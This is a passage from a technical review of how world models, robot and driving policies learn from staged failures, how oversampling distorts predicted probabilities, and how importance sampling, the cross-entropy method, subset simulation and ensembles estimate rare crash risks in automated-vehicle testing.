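World models can go wrong wherever their training data are thin, even where nothing dangerous happens. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) studies rollouts that look realistic but depart from the true dynamics, such as one in which a Pong ball jumps back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated games and robot tasks. Each task had the same number of episodes, but episode lengths varied so much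 that the 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of the video frames and the 20 smallest only 0.7%.

On the mapped tasks, signs of hallucination clustered at the edges of the region covered by the training data. The model also performed very poorly on ten tasks absent from that data. Just compressing and redrawing a picture from them gave a squared error more than 100 times as large as on familiar tasks. After further training that included the new tasks, the error was nearly as small as on the familiar ones.

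Hansen and Wang's coverage-aware training draws examples evenly across tasks instead of frames. After each of the model's two parts trained this way for 30,000 more steps, rollout quality on held-out recordings was 0.88 decibels better than the original model's, or roughly 18% less squared pixel error. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra training. The gain was 0.42 decibels when only the picture compressor used the new sampling and 0.68 when only the dynamics part did. If the effects add up, the new sampling accounts for about 0.66 of the 0.88 decibels. Hansen and Wang also tried reweighting the loss, but changing the sampling worked better.

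This is good evidence that uneven coverage causes errors, but even sampling across tasks doesn't make a rare failure within a task any more common. For that, someone has to collect the right data. In a second experiment, Hansen and Wang gathered 50 new recordings for each of the ten unseen tasks and trained the model further. They then used it for planning and scored the results from 0 to 1:

| Source of the new recordings | Planning score |
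|---|---|
| None | 0.28 |
| Random actions | 0.23 |
| Actions chosen where the model seemed likely to hallucinate | 0.33 |
| An expert policy | 0.36 |
| People playing | 0.36 |

The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. Still, recordings aimed at the model's weak spots apparently helped the planner, while recordings of random actions did not. Collecting such targeted recordings on a real road could mean causing accidents.

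### Robot failures from perturbed and half-trained policies

Simulation lets researchers collect robot failures safely. In *WorldGuide* (September 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues used two sources of failures to train a world model for robot arms. They disturbed the simulator by moving objects, adding noise to the controls and scripting mistakes such as grasping before the gripper was aligned. They also ran half-trained versions of the robot's policy, which made subtler errors such as narrowly missing an object or letting go too early. The training set had 2,000 successful and 2,000 failed runs on the LIBERO tasks, 6,600 and 5,610 on RoboTwin, and 140,000 and 17,000 on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark.

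WorldGuide's world model predicts a compressed description of future camera images, not the images themselves. After learning from both kinds of run, it trains on pairs of a success and a failure that look alike at the same stage of the same task, and learns to keep their descriptions apart. The robot's policy then trains with a reward for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a success. The success rates of the resulting policies show the contribution of each step:

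| World model used in training the policy | RoboTwin | RoboTwin, randomised scenes | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Trained on successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% | 97.5% | 69.6% | 63.0% |
| Trained on successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% | 97.8% | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| The same, plus matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 72.0% | 64.8% |

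Adding failures raised success by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and contrasting them with similar successes raised it by another 0.6 to 2.7. These gains are small but consistent. When Liu and colleagues instead paired each success with a random failure at the same task, the policy succeeded on only 78.3% of ordinary RoboTwin runs and 77.1% of randomised ones, less often than with no world model. Random pairs differ in many ways unrelated to the outcome, and the model can learn to tell them apart by those differences.

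On a real robot, WorldGuide completed 11 of 60 attempts at three difficult tasks, compared with 7 of 60 for each of two other policies. This difference could easily be due to chance, and neither of the other policies was WorldGuide trained without failures.

The matched pairs also made failures easier to recognise. Liu and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the world model's predictions and measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen success. The AUC for whole episodes rose from 0.81 to 0.87. But the AUC measures only ranking. On LIBERO, half of WorldGuide's training set is failures, and the set contains no information about how often the finished robot will fail.

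### Staged driving failures

Qu, Huang and colleagues (November 2026), in *SAFER*, applied a similar idea to driving in the simulator CARLA. Their expert is itself a trained driving policy. It labels every recorded moment with the action it would have taken and with how good it judges the situation to be. Three kinds of driver produced the recordings:

| Driver | Steps of 0.1 seconds | Collisions |
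|---|---|---|
| Expert | 10.00 million | 1,669 |
| 13 half-trained policies, with random noise | 10.05 million | 28,629 |
| Expert, with random noise and scripted mistakes | 2.00 million | 268 |

The half-trained policies crashed 17 times as often as the expert. The scripted mistakes caused no more crashes per step than the expert's normal driving, because a script delayed braking only when the expert could still stop in time. These mistakes therefore supplied the kind of near miss that Liu and Feng recommend.

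The world model predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, and its risk head estimates the probability of a collision. Qu and colleagues gave collisions 20 times the normal weight when training the risk head. They also penalised it whenever harder braking raised its estimate. Drivers brake hard in dangerous situations, so a model that learns only correlations could predict that braking causes crashes. At every step, the planner scores 270 candidate plans and subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from each score.

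Qu and colleagues tested each version on 76 routes, three times each. Adding the risk penalty to the planner cut collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km and raised the share of routes completed without a collision from 38% to 50%. Further training on the planner's own driving reduced pedestrian collisions to 8.8 per 100 km. The team then added 6.5 million steps with many more pedestrian encounters and retrained the system. Pedestrian collisions fell to 5.5 per 100 km, and collisions with vehicles fell from 20.6 to 16.0.

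All the versions learned from staged failures, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would have done without them. The last step comes closest to testing this, but its new data also made the training set larger. A comparison with other methods suggests that the data explain much of the performance. DreamerV3, an established world-model method, learned from the same recordings without the expert's labels. Its overall driving score of 0.82 was not significantly different from SAFER's 0.80, and it hit pedestrians only 1.1 times per 100 km. The labels may therefore not be essential. The recordings alone were not enough, however, since another method, TD-MPC2, scored 0.43 with them. In a second simulator, MetaDrive, with traffic designed to cause accidents, DreamerV3 crashed in 44% of runs and SAFER in 31%.

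In the last second before impact, the risk head gave at least 95% of the collisions in its own training data a probability above 0.5, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 checks of safe driving. It did much worse on the 68 collisions that the final system had while moving in its own test drives. Its median estimate for these stayed below 0.02 right up to impact, and its estimate reached 0.5 in only about one collision in 20.

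The selection effect can't explain an estimate of 0.02 a tenth of a second before impact, when a collision is almost certain. More likely, the planner chose those plans because the risk head wrongly rated them as safe, as with the car at the junction. Although the head's estimates were much too low, they still separated dangerous moments from safe ones, with an AUC of 0.95 just before impact.

### What rebalancing does to probabilities

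Rebalancing the outcomes has a predictable effect on a model's probabilities. The odds of a failure are its probability divided by the probability of no failure. By Bayes' rule, the odds in a given situation are the overall odds multiplied by how much more typical that situation is of failures than of ordinary cases. Oversampling changes only the overall odds. If π is the true failure rate and s is the share of failures in the training set, then

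corrected odds = model odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [s / (1 − s)]

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and half of the training examples are failures. If the model outputs 0.9, its odds are 9. The training odds are 1 and the true overall odds are 1/9,999, so the corrected odds are 9/9,999 and the corrected probability is about 0.0009. Other outputs change as follows:

| Output of the balanced model | Corrected probability |
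|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5 |

A planner that counts a collision as 2,000 times as bad as slowing down should slow down when the true probability of a collision exceeds 0.0005. In the balanced model, that probability corresponds to an output of about 0.83. A planner that used the uncorrected output would slow down whenever it exceeded 0.0005, so the car would hardly ever drive at normal speed. Tiny errors in outputs near 1 also change the estimated risk greatly, since an output of 0.999 in the table means a 9% risk and 0.9999 means 50%.

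Dividing the predicted odds by the weight corrects for a reweighted loss. SAFER weights collisions by 20, so with an ideal fit, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 4.8% in its training data. The planner uses the uncorrected output, which is reasonable because the developers tune the size of the penalty anyway. Before SAFER's own crashes, the risk head's estimates were 0.02, which the correction would lower to about 0.001. The risk head therefore missed those crashes even though its training exaggerated risk.

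In medical risk prediction, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022) reports that rebalancing made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome without improving its AUC. The overestimation was worse for rarer events. A paper on deaths after heart surgery, *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application* (2026), summarises similar findings for other machine-learning methods, though some of them ranked patients better after rebalancing. A large neural network may gain more from rebalancing than logistic regression, which has few coefficients and normally uses all the data at once, so it doesn't suffer from noisy batches.

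The 2022 study also found that rebalancing worsened the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate. Rescaling the odds can't fix this, because it shifts every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale. The developer has to fit another correction to data in which failures occur at their natural frequency.

### When the correction is unnecessary and when it fails

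Only selection by outcome distorts the probabilities in this way. If a developer records more driving on icy days, the data contain more skids, but the probability of skidding on ice stays the same. A model that observes the ice needs no correction, but one that doesn't will overestimate the risk on dry days. Similarly, coverage-aware training changes how often each task appears but not what happens within it. Data from half-trained policies that drive badly also don't distort a model's predictions of what follows each action, if the model sees the action and everything else that affects the outcome. But the developer still needs to know how often a car meets each situation to estimate how often it will crash.

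When selection depends on the outcome, the correction requires a known base rate, and for rare failures that rate is usually uncertain. Five failures in 50,000 natural cases give an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000. The corrected probability for an output of 0.9 could then range from 0.0003 to 0.0021. If no natural failures have been recorded, the rule of three gives only an upper bound. A simulator with staged crashes can't supply the missing rate, and a rate measured in one city may be wrong for another.

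The formula also assumes that failures in the training set resemble natural ones. Suppose half of all natural collisions involve pedestrians and half involve cyclists, but 80% of the staged ones involve pedestrians. Even if its total collision rate is right, the corrected model will overstate the risk to pedestrians by a factor of 1.6 and understate the risk to cyclists by a factor of 2.5.

Something similar may have happened with SAFER. Before Qu and colleagues added more pedestrian encounters, pedestrians were involved in about 30% of the collisions the system had when it drove itself, compared with 14% of those they analysed in the original training data. Differences in routes and traffic may explain part of the gap. A developer can check for such mismatches by holding out recordings in which events occur at their natural frequencies, leaving them unbalanced, and comparing predicted with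 observed failures for each kind of collision.

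## Importance sampling and other rare-event simulation for automated vehicles

Correcting a model trained on extra failures requires the base rate of failures, which is usually uncertain. In a simulator, the developer sets the probability of every random event, so they can make failures common and correct for this exactly. This technique, called importance sampling, reduces sampling error. Test engineers use it mainly to estimate how often an automated vehicle would crash.

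### Drawing from one distribution and weighting for another

Let x stand for all the random inputs to one simulated rollout, such as the movements of other road users. Let p(x) be their natural distribution and A the set of inputs that lead to a failure. The probability of failure is

r = ∫ 1{x in A} p(x) dx

where 1{x in A} is 1 if x leads to a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by a second distribution q, called the proposal, changes nothing:

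r = ∫ 1{x in A} [p(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx

But r is now an average over inputs drawn from q. An engineer can therefore draw n inputs from q, run the simulator on each, and calculate

estimate = (1/n) Σ 1{x<sub>i</sub> in A} w(x<sub>i</sub>), with w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w, also called the likelihood ratio, scales each failure down by as much as q made it more common. The estimate is right on average if q gives some probability to every failure that can occur under p. The method works for any simulator that can calculate both probabilities, including a language model.

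Suppose pedestrians naturally walk into the car's path in 1 of 1,000 approaches, and the engineer makes it happen in half of them. Each collision then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 rollouts there are about 500 collisions, so the estimate is about 500 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.001, which matches the true collision rate r. Reducing the relative error (the standard error divided by r) to 10% takes about 100,000 plain rollouts but only 100 weighted ones.

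Most inputs are continuous. Suppose the strength of a crosswind, X, follows a standard normal distribution, and a truck leaves its lane when X exceeds 4. The true probability r that the truck leaves its lane is about 3.2 in 100,000. With n draws from plain sampling, the relative error of the estimate is √((1 − r)/(nr)), so reaching 10% takes about 3 million draws.

Now draw from a normal distribution centred at 4 instead. About half of the draws exceed 4, and dividing one bell curve by the other gives the weight

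w(x) = e<sup>8 − 4x</sup>

Four draws might come out like this:

| Draw | Does the truck leave its lane? | Contribution, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | No | 0 |
| 3.7 | No | 0 |
| 4.2 | Yes | 15.1 |
| 5.0 | Yes | 0.6 |

Their average is 3.9 in 100,000, already close to the true value, though partly by luck. With n draws, the relative error is √((m/r² − 1)/n), where m is the average squared contribution. Here m = e<sup>16</sup> P(X > 8), which is about 5.5 times r², so a relative error of 10% takes about 450 draws. Plain sampling would need about 7,000 times as many.

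A proposal that produces more failures can give a worse estimate. If the engineer centres the proposal at 8, practically every draw is a failure, but reducing the error to 10% takes about 1.1 million draws. Most natural failures lie just above 4, where the weight is now close to 1, whereas a typical draw near 8 has a weight of about 10<sup>−14</sup>. A small sample usually contains only draws with tiny weights, so its estimate is far too low.

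A long rollout contains many random steps, and its weight is the product of the ratios at those steps. If the engineer alters 100 steps and the average squared ratio at each is 1.1, the average squared weight is 1.1<sup>100</sup>, or about 14,000. So it is better to alter only the few steps that matter.

### Finding a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The best possible proposal draws only failures, in their natural proportions. Its density is p(x)/r inside A and zero elsewhere, so every weight equals r and a single draw gives the exact answer. Nobody can use it directly, because writing it down requires r. The cross-entropy method, introduced by Reuven Rubinstein, looks for the closest match within a family of simple distributions. It needs a danger score for each rollout, such as how near the car came to a collision, and works in rounds:

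1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, starting with the natural distribution, and run the simulator on each.
2. Set a temporary threshold that only the most dangerous 10% or so of the batch exceed. If that threshold is beyond the real one, use the real one.
3. Weight the inputs that passed the threshold by p/q, so that they represent natural conditions.
4. Fit the family to these weighted inputs by maximum likelihood. The result is the next proposal.
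5. Stop once the threshold has reached the real one, and draw a fresh sample from the final proposal to estimate r.

In the crosswind example, with normal distributions of standard deviation 1 as the family and large batches, three rounds are enough:

| Round | Centre of the proposal | Threshold | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4 | 4.23 |

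A proposal centred at 4.23 needs about 450 draws, as does one centred at 4. Even with 1,000 draws in each round, the total is about a thousandth of the number plain sampling needs.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, doesn't need a family of distributions. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. In the crosswind example,

P(X > 4) = P(X > 1.28) × P(X > 2.33 given X > 1.28) × … × P(X > 4 given X > 3.72)

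With levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72, the first four factors are each 0.1 and the last is about 0.32, so their product is about 3.2 in 100,000.

To estimate the factors, the engineer draws 1,000 inputs, records the share above the first level and keeps only those. The engineer then copies these survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again, and randomly changes each copy to spread them out. A rule rejects any change that would take an input back below the level and accepts the others at rates that preserve the natural proportions. Repeating the procedure with the next level gives the next factor. Reaching a 10% relative error would take about 19,000 draws if the copies were fully independent, but in practice it takes more because they resemble the survivors they came from.

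According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving, practitioners already use subset simulation. They see its main limitation as handling scenarios with very many variables.

### Lane changes in 2016 and whole driving systems in 2018

The first large speed-ups in rare-event simulation for automated vehicles came from a simple scenario in which a slower car cuts in front of an automated one that has adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016) simulated this in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*. They found 403,581 lane changes in recordings of everyday driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and used those in which the gap was closing to fit distributions for the other car's speed, the gap and the time to collision. They then used the cross-entropy method to skew the distributions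 for the gap and the time to collision towards more dangerous values.

They counted three events. In a conflict, the automated car enters a zone around the other car that reaches 30 feet behind it. The other two were a crash and a moderate-to-fatal injury. They stopped each estimate when its 80% confidence interval was within 20% of the estimated value, and compared the simulated distance with the miles of ordinary driving needed for the same precision:

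| Event | Ordinary driving, miles | Accelerated test, miles | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

Importance sampling accounts for only part of this. For conflicts, the accelerated test needed 364 simulated lane changes, compared with 5,900 for plain simulation, a 16-fold reduction. The remaining factor of about 170 comes from leaving out the miles between lane changes, which any simulation of lane changes does. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, later built the proposal distribution from types of driver behaviour, such as cutting in fast and close. They report a speed-up of 33% over the cross-entropy method and about 10,000-fold over plain sampling.

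*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) covers a harder case than a lane change described by three numbers. It tested whole driving systems, including one that steered from rendered camera images, among five other cars on a simulated 2 km stretch of motorway in California. The rare event was a minimum time to collision below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds, depending on the test.

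O'Kelly and colleagues learned a natural distribution of other drivers' behaviour from US Department of Transportation videos of motorway traffic. They trained several neural networks to drive by generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the first one's driving from the recordings, and the first is trained to make that harder. They then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 weights in the driving networks' last layer, so that each draw gives a slightly different driver. They set the ranges of starting positions and speeds themselves. The simulated traffic therefore comes from a learned dynamics model, with all the problems that such models have in the tail.

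With about 500 variables to alter, the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling, a much smaller gain than for lane changes. It learned to box in the tested car and make the cars behind it about 20% faster.

For the system without a camera, the search for a proposal took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations. At the rarest threshold, the final 100,000 weighted draws gave an estimate of 2.0 in 100,000 with a standard error of 0.9 in 100,000. Plain sampling with all 600,000 simulations would have given a standard error of about 0.45 in 100,000, so in this test the method was less precise than plain sampling for the same number of simulations. It did better on the camera-based system, for which O'Kelly and colleagues reused the same settings and used only 20,000 simulations for the search.

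The weighted estimates were also lower than the plain ones in seven of the eight reported comparisons, once by more than half. The thresholds overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, and chance may explain much of the pattern. But a proposal distribution that rarely samples some of the failures would produce the same pattern.

### Driving results from 2026

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source system meant to drive without human supervision under set conditions. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the average human rate. An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), describes about 3,500 test episodes that took about 936 hours on several cloud servers.

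Their method keeps the weights manageable by altering one vehicle at a time, as Liu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026). For each action a surrounding vehicle could take, the program multiplies the action's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, then adds up the results for each vehicle. It makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to take its dangerous actions and lets the others behave naturally. At most moments no vehicle poses a threat, so the program changes nothing.

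A system that crashes about every 330 miles hardly needs importance sampling, since plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in 33,000 miles. A system as safe as a human driver would take 33 million miles to produce that many.

Reliable commercial software is a harder test for these methods. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a self-driving truck's planner in a scenario where another vehicle cuts in while random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driver model common in academic work crashed in 40.1% of plain simulation runs, but the commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000.

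Two learned samplers then found collisions within 300 runs each. One uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors, and 94.6% of its runs ended in a collision, mostly after very improbable errors. The other trains a diffusion model on the most dangerous runs so far. Only nine of its runs, about 3%, ended in a collision, but the errors that led to these collisions were more plausible and more varied. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision, and in the other five the planner was at fault.

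Both percentages are failure rates under altered errors, so they don't directly measure how often the truck would crash. The 2,000 plain runs are better evidence of that. None of them failed, which by the rule of three puts the natural probability below about 0.15% per cut-in. This bound still assumes that position errors are as large as the safety specification allows, because Warner and colleagues used that limit instead of measured sensor noise.

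### When the proposal misses a route to failure

Importance sampling can understate a risk even though its estimate is right on average. Suppose the truck also leaves its lane when a gust from the other side takes X below −3.5. This adds about 23 in 100,000 to the risk, bringing the total to 26 in 100,000. An engineer who knows only about gusts from the first side centres the proposal at 4, as before.

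A draw from that proposal falls below −3.5 with a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Such a draw would have a weight of several billion, and the estimate is right on average only because it can occur. In any real test, 450 draws will give an estimate of about 3.2 in 100,000, with a reported relative error of about 10%. The true risk is eight times as high, and the reported error does not reflect this gap. Plain sampling would avoid this problem, because three million draws would contain about 800 failures, most of them from the second route.

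Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. As the event becomes rarer, the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially. With any realistic number of draws, the estimate settles on the probability of the known route alone, and the apparent error stays small.

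The cross-entropy method can miss a route to failure if its family of distributions has only one peak, or if an early batch contains only one kind of failure. Splitting can miss one if all the survivors at some level descend from inputs on a single route. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily this happens, using a two-dimensional problem with two routes to failure. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one route and gave estimates about 50% too low, though its estimated error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions, but an engineer would have to know that two were enough.

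For automated vehicles, the route to failure that the search misses may be one that nobody would consider dangerous. Liu and colleagues estimate how threatening an action is by replacing the tested car with a model of human drivers. If the tested car fails where a person would cope easily, the search will not be directed towards that failure. Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

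A partial safeguard is to take a tenth of the draws from the natural distribution and the rest from the proposal, and to weight by the mixture. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single draw can't dominate the estimate. But a route that the proposal misses will appear only a tenth as often as in plain sampling, and if it is very rare, the sample will still not include it.

### How the certifiable method bounds the risk

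For some systems, an engineer can find all the routes. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses dominating points, roughly the most probable failure in each part of the failure region. In the crosswind example, these are 4 and −3.5. A mixture of proposals, one centred on each dominating point, removes the problem. If a common type of neural network defines the failure region, an optimisation program can find these points one by one, excluding the area around each before searching for the next.

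A driving system is too complicated to search directly, so Arief and colleagues first learn the failure region from simulations and then search the learned region. The learned region may omit some failures, so they deliberately make it too large and accept an upper bound on the risk instead of an exact estimate.

Their guarantee assumes orthogonal monotonicity, which means that if a scenario leads to a failure, so does any scenario at least as extreme in every variable. If a simulated scenario is safe, all milder ones must therefore be safe too. Suppose the variables are how hard the car in front brakes and how slippery the road is. If the tested car copes with braking of 6 m/s² at a slipperiness of 0.5, it must also cope with 4 m/s² at 0.3. Each safe run rules out failures in a box of milder scenarios, and the method treats everything outside the boxes as a possible failure.

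The outline of those boxes has too many corners to give each one its own proposal. Arief and colleagues therefore train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, and lower its threshold for danger until everything it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The network's boundary is smoother and has fewer dominating points, so the mixture needs fewer proposals. Importance sampling from the mixture then estimates the probability that a run falls in the region classified as dangerous. That probability can't be smaller than the true risk, because the region includes every failure. A similar construction gives a lower bound.

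In the two-dimensional problem, the bounds contained the true value at every setting, even though the first batch of samples came from the faulty single-normal search. Arief and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated car following another for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the lead car's acceleration. At one setting, the jagged outline had 5,644 dominating points, while the network's had 42. Checking whether the crash probability was below 1 in 100 million took 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds. Plain sampling would have taken an estimated 3.7 months.

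The guarantee depends on the monotonicity assumption, which is plausible for following distance and braking but could easily fail in a complete driving system. For example, an emergency braking system might respond when the car ahead brakes hard but not when it brakes gently. The method would then count gentle braking as safe because hard braking was safe, even though the car crashes in the gentle case, and the supposed upper bound could be too low. A camera system that fails to recognise one particular vehicle would also violate the assumption. The published method also assumes normally distributed inputs, although Arief and colleagues expect it to extend to mixtures of normals and other light-tailed distributions.

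*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) also learns a failure region. In a simulated cruise-control test, its estimate converged quickly to the true failure probability of 0.00845, calculated from 100 million plain samples. In a quadrotor test, the learned region missed some of the failures. Arief and colleagues designed their enlarged region to prevent this kind of error.

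### A learned emulator that guides a physics model

All these methods need a way to judge which rollouts are heading for a failure. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) used a learned dynamics model for this. They wanted to estimate how often week-long heat waves of a given strength occur over France and the American Midwest in PlaSim, a relatively simple physics-based climate model. PlaSim takes little enough compute that they could check their estimates against 50,000 direct runs.

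They first trained an emulator, a fast learned copy of PlaSim, on 100 simulated years. Then they started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and used a form of splitting to steer them towards a heat wave in early August. Every five days in the later part of July, the emulator made 100 forecasts from each run's current state. They were more likely to duplicate runs with a hotter average forecast and more likely to stop the others. A slight change in air pressure made the copies drift apart, and weights kept track of the selection.

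The 400 guided runs matched the direct runs for events as rare as once in 50,000 years, whereas 400 unguided runs were accurate only for events up to about as rare as once in 50 years. For a once-in-10,000-years event, guided runs were more than 100 times faster by most measures of efficiency, but about 10 times faster for the precision of the French estimates.

Ordinary splitting scored runs by their current temperature, and its results levelled off at about the once-in-100-years event, as if hotter weeks were impossible. Most extreme heat waves don't develop from weeks that are already hot, so ordinary splitting discarded the runs that would have led to them. The crosswind proposal missed a route to failure in the same way.

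In 50,000 runs on its own, the emulator got the frequency of heat waves wrong, even for events expected about once a decade. It was still useful for selecting PlaSim runs because it only had to rank them, and the weights corrected for the selection. A poor ranking makes the estimates noisier, and with few runs the estimates can miss a whole class of events, as happened with ordinary splitting. But PlaSim generates the weather, so the emulator's temperature errors do not enter the result. A developer whose learned model underpredicts danger may therefore still be able to use it to decide where to concentrate runs of a better simulator.

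### The simulator's risk and the real one

Lancelin and colleagues state that their work does not address how well PlaSim's extremes represent the real world. More generally, importance sampling and splitting reduce sampling error but not model error.

In the crosswind example, suppose the simulator uses a standard deviation of 1, but the real value is different:

| Real standard deviation | Real probability that X exceeds 4, per 100,000 | Compared with the simulator |
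|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.14 times |
| 1.0 | 3.2 | the same |
| 1.1 | 14 | 4.4 times |
| 1.2 | 43 | 13 times |

With 45,000 draws from the proposal, the 95% confidence interval is about 3.1 to 3.2 in 100,000. If the real standard deviation is 1.2, the true risk is about 13 times as high, and the simulation results would not reveal this. The estimate can also be too high, as the first row shows.

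A thousand wind measurements would easily distinguish a standard deviation of 1.2 from one of 1, but they might not reveal a problem confined to the tail. Suppose the standard deviation is 1 on 99% of occasions and 3 on the other 1%. The overall standard deviation is then only 1.04, but the risk is about 30 times the simulator's estimate. There is a 39% chance that none of the thousand measurements exceeds 4.

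Importance sampling lets an engineer test different assumptions without running new simulations. To estimate the risk for a standard deviation of 1.2, the engineer can keep the original 450 draws and recalculate the weights with the new p, which gives about 43 in 100,000 with a relative error of about 8%. But the engineer still has to think of testing 1.2, and reweighting can't add anything that the simulator leaves out. If a simulated cart track has no wall, the probability of hitting the wall is zero under every proposal distribution.

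*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review, criticises work that reports failure rates without evidence that they reflect real-world outcomes. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probabilities are meaningful only if the traffic model is accurate, though the dangerous scenarios they find may be useful even if it isn't.

Liu and colleagues try to close the gap by making simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle. They adjust how often this happens until the simulated mix of crash types matches real crash statistics. But those statistics describe crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around an automated car.

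How much the remaining error matters depends on the estimated crash rate. If the simulator exaggerated Autoware's crash rate 13-fold, Autoware would still crash more than 70 times as often as a human driver. But if a simulated car crashed half as often as a human driver and the simulator understated its crash rate 13-fold, the real car would crash more than six times as often as a human driver.

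## Ensembles and other estimates of what a model does not know

Importance sampling does not reveal errors in the simulator itself. To look for them, developers often train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task and compare their predictions. When the models disagree, at least one must be wrong, which is a reason to plan cautiously. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are right, because models trained on the same data can all miss the same danger.

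### Measuring disagreement

Ensemble members usually have the same design and training data, but they start from different random weights and process the examples in different orders. Sometimes each member trains on its own random sample of the data. The members make similar predictions where examples are plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread out where examples are scarce, because the random differences have more influence there.

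If K members predict f<sub>1</sub>, …, f<sub>K</sub> for the same state and action, and f̄ is their mean, the simplest measure of disagreement is the variance:

disagreement = Σ (f<sub>k</sub> − f̄)² / (K − 1)

Suppose five models predict that a car will stop within 18, 20, 21, 22 and 24 metres. The mean is 21 metres and the sample variance is 5 square metres, so the standard deviation is about 2.2 metres.

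When the members are probabilistic, each one also predicts how random the outcome is. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, separate this randomness from disagreement with the Jensen–Rényi divergence. It takes the entropy (a measure of spread) of all the members' distributions pooled together and subtracts the average entropy of the individual distributions. For two members that predict bell curves with the same standard deviation s and means a distance d apart, their version reduces to

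disagreement = −ln[(1 + e<sup>−d²/(4s²)</sup>) / 2]

If the two predictions are 2 metres apart, the disagreement is 0.38 when s is 1 metre but 0.005 when s is 10 metres. It is zero when the predictions are identical, however wide they are. If every member gives a pedestrian a one in ten chance of stepping out, this measure therefore does not flag the risk, and the planner has to account for it separately. Seo's later method StressDream searches for such outcomes.

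### What a planner does with disagreement

A planner that trusts a single model tends to choose options whose danger the model understates, as with the car at the junction. An ensemble can counteract this. Suppose five models estimate the collision risk of two ways to turn:

| Collision risk per 1,000 | Careful turn | Tight turn |
|---|---|---|
| Five estimates | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 10 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.0 |
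| Mean plus one standard deviation | 4.7 | 6.9 |
| Highest estimate | 5 | 10 |

A planner that uses the mean takes the tight turn. It takes the careful turn if it adds a penalty of one standard deviation, uses the most pessimistic member's prediction, or rejects any option with a standard deviation above 2. With a penalty of only 0.3 standard deviations, it still takes the tight turn, at 4.18 against 4.21 for the careful turn.

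PETS (Chua et al., 2018) made ensembles of probabilistic models popular for planning. It samples futures from the ensemble's members and averages the predicted rewards, so it accounts for uncertainty but doesn't penalise it. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, added caution for policies that learn from a fixed data set and can't try actions out. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) describes MOPO as subtracting an uncertainty estimate from the reward, and MOReL as ending an imagined rollout with a penalty once it leaves the situations the data covers.

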